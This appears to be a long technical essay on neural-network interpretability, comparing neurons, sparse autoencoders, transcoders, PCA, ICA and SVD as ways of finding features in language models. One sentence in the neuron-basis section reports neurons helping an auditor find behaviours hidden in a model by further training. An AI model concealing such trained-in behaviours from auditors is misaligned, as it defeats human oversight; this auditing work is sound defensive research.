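Many early comparisons of SAE features with neurons used the wrong coordinates. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, researchers who trace circuits had compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP's output, W_out h. Those are axes of the residual stream, not neurons, which are the coordinates of h.

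Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research lab Transluce, compared the two in Llama-3.1 8B, using sentences that need a singular or a plural verb. "The secretaries near the cars", for example, should continue with "have" and not "has". They estimated how much each component affected the gap between the two verbs' scores, kept the k components with the largest effects, and set all the others to their average values. If m is the average gap, the *faithfulness* of the resulting circuit is

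(m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

The faithfulness is 0.9 if the gap is 4 for the whole model, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0 with nothing kept. A reverse test removed only the circuit, which should eliminate the model's preference for the right verb.

Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs, and the ratio was similar in Gemma-2 2B. At first, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. This gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to a better way of estimating effects, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their current values and needs only one gradient calculation. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results on both tests, in a model with about 459,000 neurons at every token.

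Arora and colleagues suspect that neurons do better because the hidden layer has a privileged basis and the MLP's output doesn't. The symmetry argument supports this. Each active neuron adds its column of W_out to the stream, and nothing in the architecture aligns that column with the stream's axes. If the column points in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream, its 2,048 largest coordinates hold only about 93% of its squared length, so preserving one neuron's effect takes thousands of output coordinates. The measured factor is smaller than this, presumably because several neurons in a layer can share the same axes. One could test the explanation by randomly rotating h before choosing the circuit. If the privileged basis is the reason, the circuits should become much larger.

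A small circuit doesn't prove that each of its neurons has one meaning, since the same 200 neurons could do unrelated things in other texts. A second experiment gives better evidence about individual neurons. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing any group except the one for the general idea of a state changed the model's top answer. With the Texas group suppressed, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The experiment shows that some neurons have clear roles, but not how common they are, because a person chose the 23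 neurons.

### The car and the dogs again

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, went back to the InceptionV1 circuit and found that nothing reads the combination of dog neurons. This seriously undermines the old interpretation, in which the car was stored there so that later neurons could recover it. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

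If this neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, then its inputs share a property that had gone unrecognised. That explanation is plausible, but people are good at finding plausible explanations, and texts that activate random directions can look coherent too. A good test would be to show the network V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

Cammarata's retraining experiment is stronger evidence. He trained new versions of InceptionV1 with the same number of neurons and the same training images, but added ordinary architectural improvements that later researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. In these versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the original last layer had been unreadable because it had too many features for its neurons, the architectural improvements should not have been enough to fix it.

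He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. The smaller networks seem to have grouped related things and lost some detail, whereas the theory of packing suggests that a network short of room should put unrelated features together, because they rarely occur together. The toy models couldn't show this grouping because their features were related only by how often they occurred together. A real network may lose little by treating two similar cars alike.

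Limited capacity may sometimes produce polysemantic neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes language models that allow only the strongest few MLP neurons to be active at a time. Their neurons are highly monosemantic, and one case study uses them to trace how compression produces polysemantic neurons. The result from image models may therefore not carry over to language models.

Some researchers found the essay unconvincing for broader reasons. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's measurements, because one can know what every neuron in a circuit responds to without knowing how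 thousands of them produce an answer.

### What counts as one job

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Because a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, he counts its two signs separately and calls each a *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

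The 90% is not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model, the tools and the definition of success all changed. Much of the difference depends on what counts as a single function for a neuron.

Many of the mixed neurons that remain show what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new responses alongside its old ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata says these responses are related because each one grew out of the one before, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

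This distinction is useful because a neuron that grows to cover neighbouring concepts isn't storing arbitrary pairs. But it also makes the claim harder to refute. A reader can connect almost any two topics through a few intermediate steps, so evidence for the connection has to come from watching the neuron during training, not from an explanation made afterwards. Cammarata followed neurons through training, including the least readable ones he could find in the original InceptionV1 architecture, and reports that they grew in this way too.

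Counting poles separately can also hide a form of packing. In the toy models, a network often stored two rare features in opposite directions along one dimension. A gated neuron with French text at its positive pole and dogs at its negative pole would be an example of this, but an audit of poles would count it as two clean poles. A layer could store up to twice as many features as it has neurons this way.

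The two poles of a neuron can respond to different things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that the input directions that most strongly drive the two poles are nearly perpendicular. Their outputs are less independent, because both poles write along the same column of W_out, with opposite signs. For the poles to work as separate features, a later layer would have to read the negative of that column as "dogs", and not just as "less French". The 90% figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

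### Weak activations

The share of neurons with a single function also depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates, more weakly, for MAGA hats and people around him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When his tool listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, the next word was often "boat", which the tool could not detect because it used only the preceding text.

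One would expect to find packing in weak activations. Some toy neurons, for example, mixed features only in their weaker responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in Gemma 3 4B. They tested how easily a judge could tell one neuron's activating examples from another's, and ran the same test on the features of a transcoder, a learned dictionary that imitates an MLP. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the full range of activations.

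This may not matter if the model makes little use of its weak activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, relies on them. The experts that the model chooses for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 strongest and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

They call this effect modest, which is fair for removing more than nine tenths of the activations. But it isn't negligible by the standards of model design, since SwiGLU's advantage over plain ReLU was only about 2.5% in Shazeer's comparison. The two percentages come from different models and data, but the weak activations together seem to do something that developers would want to keep.

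We also can't learn much from the experiment about what any particular weak activation means. Thousands of weak activations might together carry useful information, or they might mostly provide a background level that the rest of the model depends on. Replacing each one with its average value, as Arora and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How many neurons does a token need?

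The 2.9% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters to see how the result changes with size. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP. The study reversed the earlier experiment by fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep.

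In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed rose, because the larger models have many more neurons.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
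| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The rise doesn't make individual neurons less readable. A larger model may simply compute more things about each token. The comparison is also slightly stricter for large models, because they usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss allows them a smaller absolute error. Still, explaining a model's behaviour by its active neurons would require listing 286,000 of them for one token of Gemma 3 27B. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they explained a single choice between two verbs.

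The shares are harder to reconcile with the claim that each neuron has one function. If Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its neurons on a typical token, then the average neuron is needed on about one token in five. A neuron that only detects the Titanic would hardly ever be needed. Many neurons in dense models must therefore have a broad function, such as one related to grammar, or several functions, or weak activations that the model uses all the time. The loss measurements don't show which of these is true. inneratom-ai plans to label neurons and test the 90% figure directly.

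The group also found that the 7.8% figure overstates the sparsity of Goodfire's model because it leaves out the shared expert. This expert is always on, unlike those the model chooses for each token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% without exceeding the 2.9% limit.

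A mixture of experts can also make neurons look cleaner than they would in a dense model, because its router sends each expert only some of the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

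### Can a description predict a neuron?

If a neuron has a clear meaning, a short description should allow someone to predict what it will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write such descriptions, which they then tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and guessed whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
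- **Simulation.** They removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- **Input synthesis.** They used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score overstates how reliably the judge can pick out passages where a neuron fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of a hundred, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time whether or not it fires. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire in only 16% of the flagged passages. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier. A judge told only that the neuron relates to ships could tell a passage about the Titanic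 from a recipe, but not from a passage about a ferry.

Simulation is a better test because it requires the right activations at the right tokens and measures their effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations. Input synthesis is impressive because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce record activations. The neuron could still have a second, unrelated function that the description leaves out.

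Tigges and colleagues looked for such second functions by examining circuits instead of texts. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in each context and which later ones use its output, then grouped contexts with similar connections into *modes*. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The others had a few modes, and the researchers accept that some of these neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

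### What a neuron writes

A neuron with several kinds of input may still have only one effect. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1 8B that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic if judged by them alone. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

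This matters for superposition because a neuron always writes along the same column of W_out. If a neuron represented both French and dogs, that column would normally have to contain a component for each, and the neuron would add both even when only one was present. Other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted component, as they did in the toy model that computed absolute values.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read neurons' output directions, looking for neurons that contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They estimate that this happens in at most about 1% of cases, which is fairly direct evidence against the kind of compressed computation in which one neuron serves ten or twelve features.

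The lens only detects concepts that match a single token, which limits what they could have found. A neuron that wrote "John" together with some abstract grammatical signal might appear to write only "John". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), who present an improved version of the lens in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some of the gradients it averages are also very noisy and corrupt the result.

Shone and Dunlap also respond to two other common objections to studying neurons. One is that the same output direction might mean different things in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

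The other objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. The hypothetical neuron for British scientists would be an example.

Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in open models, neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output directions steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

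### What learned dictionaries add

The features that transcoders and SAEs find are often individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these *neuron features* account for between 58% and 83% of all feature activity, depending on model size. They are much rarer in early layers.

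The remaining features seem less closely tied to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the real MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The transcoder as a whole had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP. Its neuron features alone did just as well, but the other features alone reached only about 0.05. In one type of transcoder, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting directions, as Korznikov and colleagues had noticed in SAEs.

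They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. Even with a million features each, the two transcoders shared only about 22,000, close to the number of neuron poles (20,480) in the layer they imitated. If the layer represented far more features than it has neurons, one might expect transcoders this large to find more of them in both runs. But only about half of the shared features were neuron features, so the layer may have as many as 11,500 stable features that don't match a single neuron. Very rare features, which in theory are the best candidates for superposition, are also the least likely to appear in both runs.

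Neurons are clearly weaker than transcoder features at detecting specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 such phrases and checked whether the unit that best predicted each phrase actually fired on it. The transcoder had such a feature for 75.6% of the phrases, while the neurons had one for almost none. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in 2023 for phrases such as "social security". Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, matched 20.1% of the phrases. Having more neurons therefore seems to give more phrases their own neuron, as one would expect if smaller models represented them in superposition.

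But the model may not represent a phrase as a separate feature, and the transcoder might create a feature for it only because the words often appear together in text. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents the phrases their transcoders find.

The colour red is harder to explain this way. To translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B uses three neurons in layer 22, all of them polysemantic. The transcoder found clean features for red by combining two to four neurons. When one of these neurons and a red feature were both active, the activations formed a cluster separate from the neuron's other uses. In this one example, the neurons seem to represent a concept jointly.

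Nearly all these comparisons of language models use other language models as judges. People have judged more of the comparisons for image networks, and they have favoured learned directions. In three online experiments with 481 participants, explanations based on learned dictionaries were easier to recognise than those based on neurons. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons. Cammarata could reply that he also finds older image networks messy, and that their architecture is the cause. Having people compare neurons with learned directions in one of his retrained networks would show whether he is right.

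### What the results refute

In current models, the strong activations of most neurons have meanings that we can describe and check by experiment, so neurons aren't generally unreadable. That may not have been true of the models that people studied in 2023. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixtures of experts have made neurons sparser. It would also be worth applying the tools of 2026 to the one-layer model in which the median neuron scored 0. A high score would mean that the old methods were at fault, and a low score would mean that the models have changed.

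The claim that MLP layers pack many unrelated features into each neuron is now much less likely to be true, at least for strong activations in later layers. Milder forms of packing remain possible. Two features could share a neuron, one through positive activations and the other through negative ones. Word pairs could share neurons in early layers, and weak activations could carry mixtures that the audits don't cover. Superposition also doesn't require every neuron to be polysemantic, since common features can get their own neurons, and many neurons in dense models seem to be active on a large share of tokens.

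These findings are compatible with packing in the residual stream, and readable neurons make packing easier to argue for. Llama-3.1 8B has about 112 neurons for every axis of its stream, so the neurons can't all write different concepts to it without overlap. Linsefors expects this combination of a packed stream and unpacked neurons.

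## What PCA can and cannot recover

The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so interpreting it requires looking for other directions. PCA is an old way to find some that takes little compute and needs no labels or trained dictionary. Whether its directions match features depends on how the network arranges those features.

PCA subtracts the average activation vector from each activation vector to get a centered vector h, and computes the covariance matrix C, which is the average of hhᵀ. The variance along a unit vector u is uᵀCu. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, sorted by the variance along each one.

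### Why PCA survives rotation

If we rotate the residual stream by R, the covariance matrix C becomes RCRᵀ and each component v becomes Rv. An activation h has the same projection onto the component after rotation, since (Rv)·(Rh) = v·h. PCA therefore finds the same components, up to that rotation, in every rotated copy of a model.

Any invertible map can be applied to an attention head's value vectors without changing the model's outputs, as long as the weights that read them are adjusted to compensate. For example, doubling one coordinate and halving the weights that read it quadruples the variance along that axis, which may change which principal component comes first. The results of PCA on value vectors therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

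In the residual stream, PCA can recover features perfectly if they are perpendicular, uncorrelated and unequal in variance. Suppose half of all texts are French and a tenth, independently, mention a dog. The network adds 5 units along one direction for French and 5 units along a perpendicular direction for dogs. The variances are 25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 for French and 25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.25 for dogs, so the first component is the French direction and the second is the dog direction, even if neither lies along a coordinate axis.

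### What packing does to it

PCA can't return more components than there are dimensions. Llama-3.1 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so if it held 65,536 features, at least 61,440 of them would have no component of their own.

PCA's components are also perpendicular, while features in superposition generally aren't. If two independent, equally common features are at 60 degrees to each other, the first component lies halfway between them and responds equally to both. The second responds positively to one feature and negatively to the other. PCA therefore finds the sum and difference of the two features instead of the features themselves, even though two dimensions are enough to represent both.

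Sorting by variance also puts rare features late in the list, among directions that may be mostly noise, however much those features matter when they occur. A feature that has the value 1 with probability p and is 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a feature present on half of tokens and about 0.001 for one present on a thousandth of them. The rare feature would need a value about 16 times as large to have the same variance. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on naming a sport, for example, the part of the representation that mattered most carried only a small share of the variance.

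### Three colours in a plane

PCA can fail completely even when the features are easy to see in a plot, as with the three colours at 120 degrees. If each colour is present independently with probability 0.01, with a value between 0 and 1 when present, about 97% of the activation vectors are at the origin. Of the rest, 99% contain a single colour and lie on one of three rays.

Because the colours are independent and have the same variance σ², the covariance matrix is

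C = σ² (w_1w_1ᵀ + w_2w_2ᵀ + w_3w_3ᵀ)

The directions are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The squares of their horizontal coordinates sum to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, and those of their vertical coordinates to 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The products of the two coordinates are 0, −√3/4 and √3/4, which cancel. So

C = (3/2) σ² I

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is the same in every direction, and every pair of perpendicular directions is an equally good answer. A PCA program will still print a pair, but chance variation in the sample determines which one. A round Gaussian cloud with the same variance would have the same covariance matrix, so PCA can't distinguish three rays from no structure at all.

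Making one colour more common helps only partly. If red has a larger variance than the other two, the first component lies along red. The second must be perpendicular to red, so it measures green minus blue.

### Where the missing information is

Covariance uses only averages of products of two coordinates. The rays show up in averages of higher powers. Measured along a direction at an angle θ to red, the average cubed deviation from the mean is proportional to cos 3θ. This is largest at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, which are exactly the three colours. (The average fourth power happens to be the same in every direction, so kurtosis would miss them in this example.)

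Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of information. It first rescales the data so that the variance is the same in every direction (whitening), then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. Whitening makes the two features at 60 degrees perpendicular, so ICA can recover both. Rare features are also no longer at a disadvantage, because a feature with a p of 0.001 has a kurtosis of about 1,000 and so stands out more than a common one.

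ICA assumes that the features are independent, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that there are no more features than dimensions. The three colours in two dimensions violate the last assumption. ICA might find red, but its second direction would have to be perpendicular to red, and no colour lies in that direction.

Sparse dictionary learning, the method behind SAEs, drops the limit on the number of directions. It assumes instead that only a few features are present at a time, and it needs many examples in which they occur in different combinations. The colours suit it well because most of the nonzero vectors contain only one colour.

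Sparse dictionary learning handles features that imply each other badly. Everything red is coloured, so a dictionary can use fewer active entries by learning "red" and "coloured but not red" instead of "red" and "coloured". *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures this problem, which is called feature absorption. An SAE feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason. With most SAE designs, absorption got worse as the dictionary grew. Even a dictionary with enough entries can therefore return the wrong directions when its assumptions fail. The artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues also showed that training may miss rare features even when they are independent.

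Language model activations seem to have structure in their higher-order statistics. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) projected a million activation vectors from each of three small language models onto different directions. The projections onto random directions were nearly Gaussian. Those onto SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, although the SAEs were not trained for this, and those onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian.

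Two expert annotators then examined ICA components. The first gave a usable label to 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, and was highly confident in 127 of the labels. The second tested those 127 by writing new sentences that should or shouldn't activate each component, and rejected none of the labels but found six only partly supported. For example, one component in GPT-2 responded to video-game talk but not to a sentence about dinner with the same grammar.

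Ranking ICA components by non-Gaussianity also has a bias. The most non-Gaussian components tended to depend on a single token or a short phrase, while those that depended on more context were closer to Gaussian. This ranking may therefore put a broad feature, such as the topic of a document, far down the list.

### How PCA and packing trade off

A network can learn to do something like PCA. A linear autoencoder reconstructs its input best by keeping the top principal components, a result that *Position* (2025), a paper on uses for SAEs, credits to Baldi and Hornik. This is why the linear toy models never stored features in superposition. With a ReLU, the network can learn either the PCA-like solution or superposition.

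In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store three pairs of features in two dimensions. The two features in a pair were always present together, but their values were unrelated. When the pairs were rare, the six feature directions formed a hexagon, with each pair side by side. As the pairs became more common, the features gradually collapsed into their principal components. When the pairs were very common, the network's solution was equivalent to PCA.

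A short calculation shows why merging a pair can be attractive. Call its values a and b. The two principal components are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If each value is a random number between 0 and 1 when the pair is present, and zero otherwise, the variances are

7p/12 − p²/2 for the sum, and p/12 for the difference

For a rare pair, the sum carries about seven times as much variance as the difference, so a network that keeps only the sum loses little information about the pair. But rarity also makes it easier to pack both features, so the network can keep the difference too. Elhage and colleagues concluded that correlation between features favours PCA, rarity favours packing, and features that are both rare and correlated produce mixtures of the two.

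### PCA on a narrow set of inputs

PCA is easier to justify on a narrow set of inputs, because the toy networks represented features that occur together in nearly perpendicular directions when they had enough dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If language models do the same, the features active in chess commentary may barely overlap with each other, although they overlap with features for recipes or tax law. Those other features are mostly absent from a collection of chess commentary, so they contribute little to the covariance matrix.

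This makes PCA reasonable on such a collection, but it doesn't guarantee that each component is a feature. If perpendicular features have equal variances, PCA can return any rotation of them, and if they are correlated, it returns their sums and differences. Narrowing the inputs helps with correlation that arises because features appear together. In the toy data, once both members of a pair are always present, their values are uncorrelated, but they also have equal variances, so PCA would find the plane they lie in and return arbitrary directions within it. The space that the local features span is therefore more reliable than the individual components.

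One could also divide the activations into many small regions and run PCA in each. *SplInterp* (2025) compares this with an SAE on 100 points in a plane that formed three clusters. The SAE reconstructed the points more accurately than replacing each with the centre of its cluster, but less accurately than using cluster centres plus one principal component per cluster. According to the paper, SAEs give up some accuracy for interpretability. Local PCA produces a separate list of components for each region, so it does not show when two regions use the same feature.

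### Where PCA works in practice

**Contrasts.** Suppose we have pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are in French. Subtracting one activation vector from the other cancels what the prompts share, so most of the remaining variance should come from the language, however rare French is in ordinary text. But if every difference is French minus English, the average difference is the French direction, and PCA removes it when it subtracts the mean. To avoid this, one can mix the order of subtraction, or skip PCA and use the average difference.

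*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in Gemma-2 models. It measured concept detection by AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. On average, PCA on texts with the concept scored 0.652, PCA on differences between randomly paired texts scored 0.712, and the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.942.

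Random pairs are a weak contrast, because in many of them the concept appears in both texts or in neither, and the two texts also differ in many other ways. The result therefore doesn't show how well PCA works on carefully matched prompts. But if labels are available, the difference in averages uses them more fully than PCA does.

**Curves and circles.** The weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models each lie in a plane. If the seven days are evenly spaced, PCA on their activations recovers this plane, but the axes it returns within the plane are arbitrary. This doesn't matter for studying the circle itself, since PCA keeps the related features in one picture. PCA is less useful for unrelated features that share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra in an example by Ivanov and colleagues. A curve that bends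 through many dimensions is harder to recover than a circle, because PCA spreads it over many components, which can look like separate properties.

For a fixed number of dimensions, no linear projection reconstructs activations with a lower squared error than PCA. Ashkboos and colleagues relied on this property to shrink language models by deleting low-variance components, which didn't require each component to have an interpretable meaning.

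### When one component takes nearly everything

Outlier axes and massive activations make the top components hard to interpret in large models, and rotating the stream doesn't help.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component carried between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1 8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%. Liu and Han instead scale every activation vector to length one before analysing it. ICA then converged in eight of GPT-2's twelve layers, up from two, but scaling discards any information in the vector's length.

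A dominant component also makes it easy to overrate a reconstruction. If it carries a share s of the variance and a method reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − s)

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance and still missed 33% of everything outside the first component.

PCA has an advantage over SAEs in that its first component is well defined. An SAE can build that component from one feature or from several that point partly along it and cancel in other directions. A common type of SAE limits how many features are active but not how large they are, so its training doesn't favor any one of these solutions. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important SAE features had no match in another SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features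 chosen at random. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a simpler outcome, in which two SAE features pointing in opposite directions reconstruct most of the first component.

PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be combined. Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, trained an SAE on the rest and then added the component back. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in other runs, compared with between 4 and 39.5% before. The error outside the first component fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

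### PCA against sparse autoencoders

In an early comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe directions in small Pythia models and then predict their activations from the descriptions. The predictions were more accurate for SAE features than for principal components, random directions or the axes of the residual stream. This advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the final layer SAE features did little better than the alternatives.

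Cunningham and colleagues also edited activations to change which name a model used to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". They needed to change fewer SAE features than principal components to get the same effect. This result is better evidence than the descriptions, because later controls found that SAEs can score well on descriptions even in random networks.

Researchers have more recently examined why SAEs outperform PCA. PCA with a fixed set of 64 components uses the same 64 for every token, while an SAE can use a different 64 features for each. A fairer comparison keeps all the principal components and uses the 64 with the largest coefficients for each token. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs outperformed this version of PCA too, but still left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

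*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the benefit of choosing PCA components separately for each input, using two models that summarise each place on Earth as a vector. With 16 components per place, this closed 67% of the gap between fixed PCA and an SAE in one model and 50% in the other. At least half of the SAE's apparent advantage over PCA therefore came from this freedom to choose rather than from its larger set of learned directions. The proportion could be quite different in a language model.

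Good reconstruction isn't the goal. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could memorise every vector and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, yet explain nothing.

Tests on known concepts are more useful. In Liu and Han's comparison, a classifier had to recognise concepts, such as the topic of a news article, from a few directions. ICA consistently did better than PCA and about as well as publicly available SAEs. Like PCA, ICA can't return more directions than there are dimensions, so much of PCA's disadvantage on these concepts must come from ranking components by variance and requiring them to be perpendicular. The concepts were fairly common, however, and a larger dictionary should matter more for rare features, which such tests seldom include.

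On AxBench, SAE features chosen by their published descriptions detected concepts only slightly better than PCA, scoring 0.695 against 0.652. The comparison was uneven because PCA was fitted using examples of each concept. When Wu and colleagues also used labelled examples to choose the SAE features, the score rose to 0.917. So the SAEs often contained a good direction for a concept, but it was difficult to find.

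For steering a model towards a concept, SAE features scored 0.165 out of 2 and PCA scored 0.105. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better results from SAEs by labelling features with tags from Stack Exchange posts. Their features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but not as well as prompting. They didn't test whether PCA would gain as much from similar labelling.

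Results from models outside language are consistent with PCA ranking components by variance. In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology* (2025), the first principal component of a galaxy-image model separated smooth galaxies from those with disks or other structure, with a correlation of up to 0.87. Components after the 64th matched human labels no better than chance, while later SAE features still matched them to some extent. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that PCA's tenth component combined two properties of detector signals that an SAE had separated.

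### Singular vectors of the weights

Researchers can also look for directions in a model's weights, without running any text through it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths. For W_in, the columns of V are directions in the residual stream, and the first is the one that W_in amplifies most. Finding them is equivalent to running PCA on the rows of W_in without subtracting their mean. As with PCA on activations, rotating the residual stream rotates these directions with it. SVD also has the same limitation with superposition, since its perpendicular directions can't match every feature when the stream holds more features than it has dimensions.

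Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. If the columns of W are unit vectors in these directions, then WWᵀ has eigenvalue 2 along the line and 3/2 everywhere in the plane. SVD therefore separates heads and tails from rock, paper and scissors. But it can't separate rock from paper, and it puts heads and tails on a single singular vector with opposite signs. They use this decomposition to study which features share a subspace, which it can show even when it can't recover the individual directions.

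The strengths in Σ also contain no information about the data. An MLP may strongly amplify a direction that almost never occurs in text and weakly amplify one that occurs on every token.

The singular vectors of an attention head's value matrix partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as does PCA on its value vectors. The product of the value and output matrices doesn't depend on that choice, so its SVD is more meaningful. SVD of an MLP's output matrix mixes the columns of different neurons. The architecture treats the neuron axes as special, and the 2026 results suggest that reading the columns one at a time is often better.
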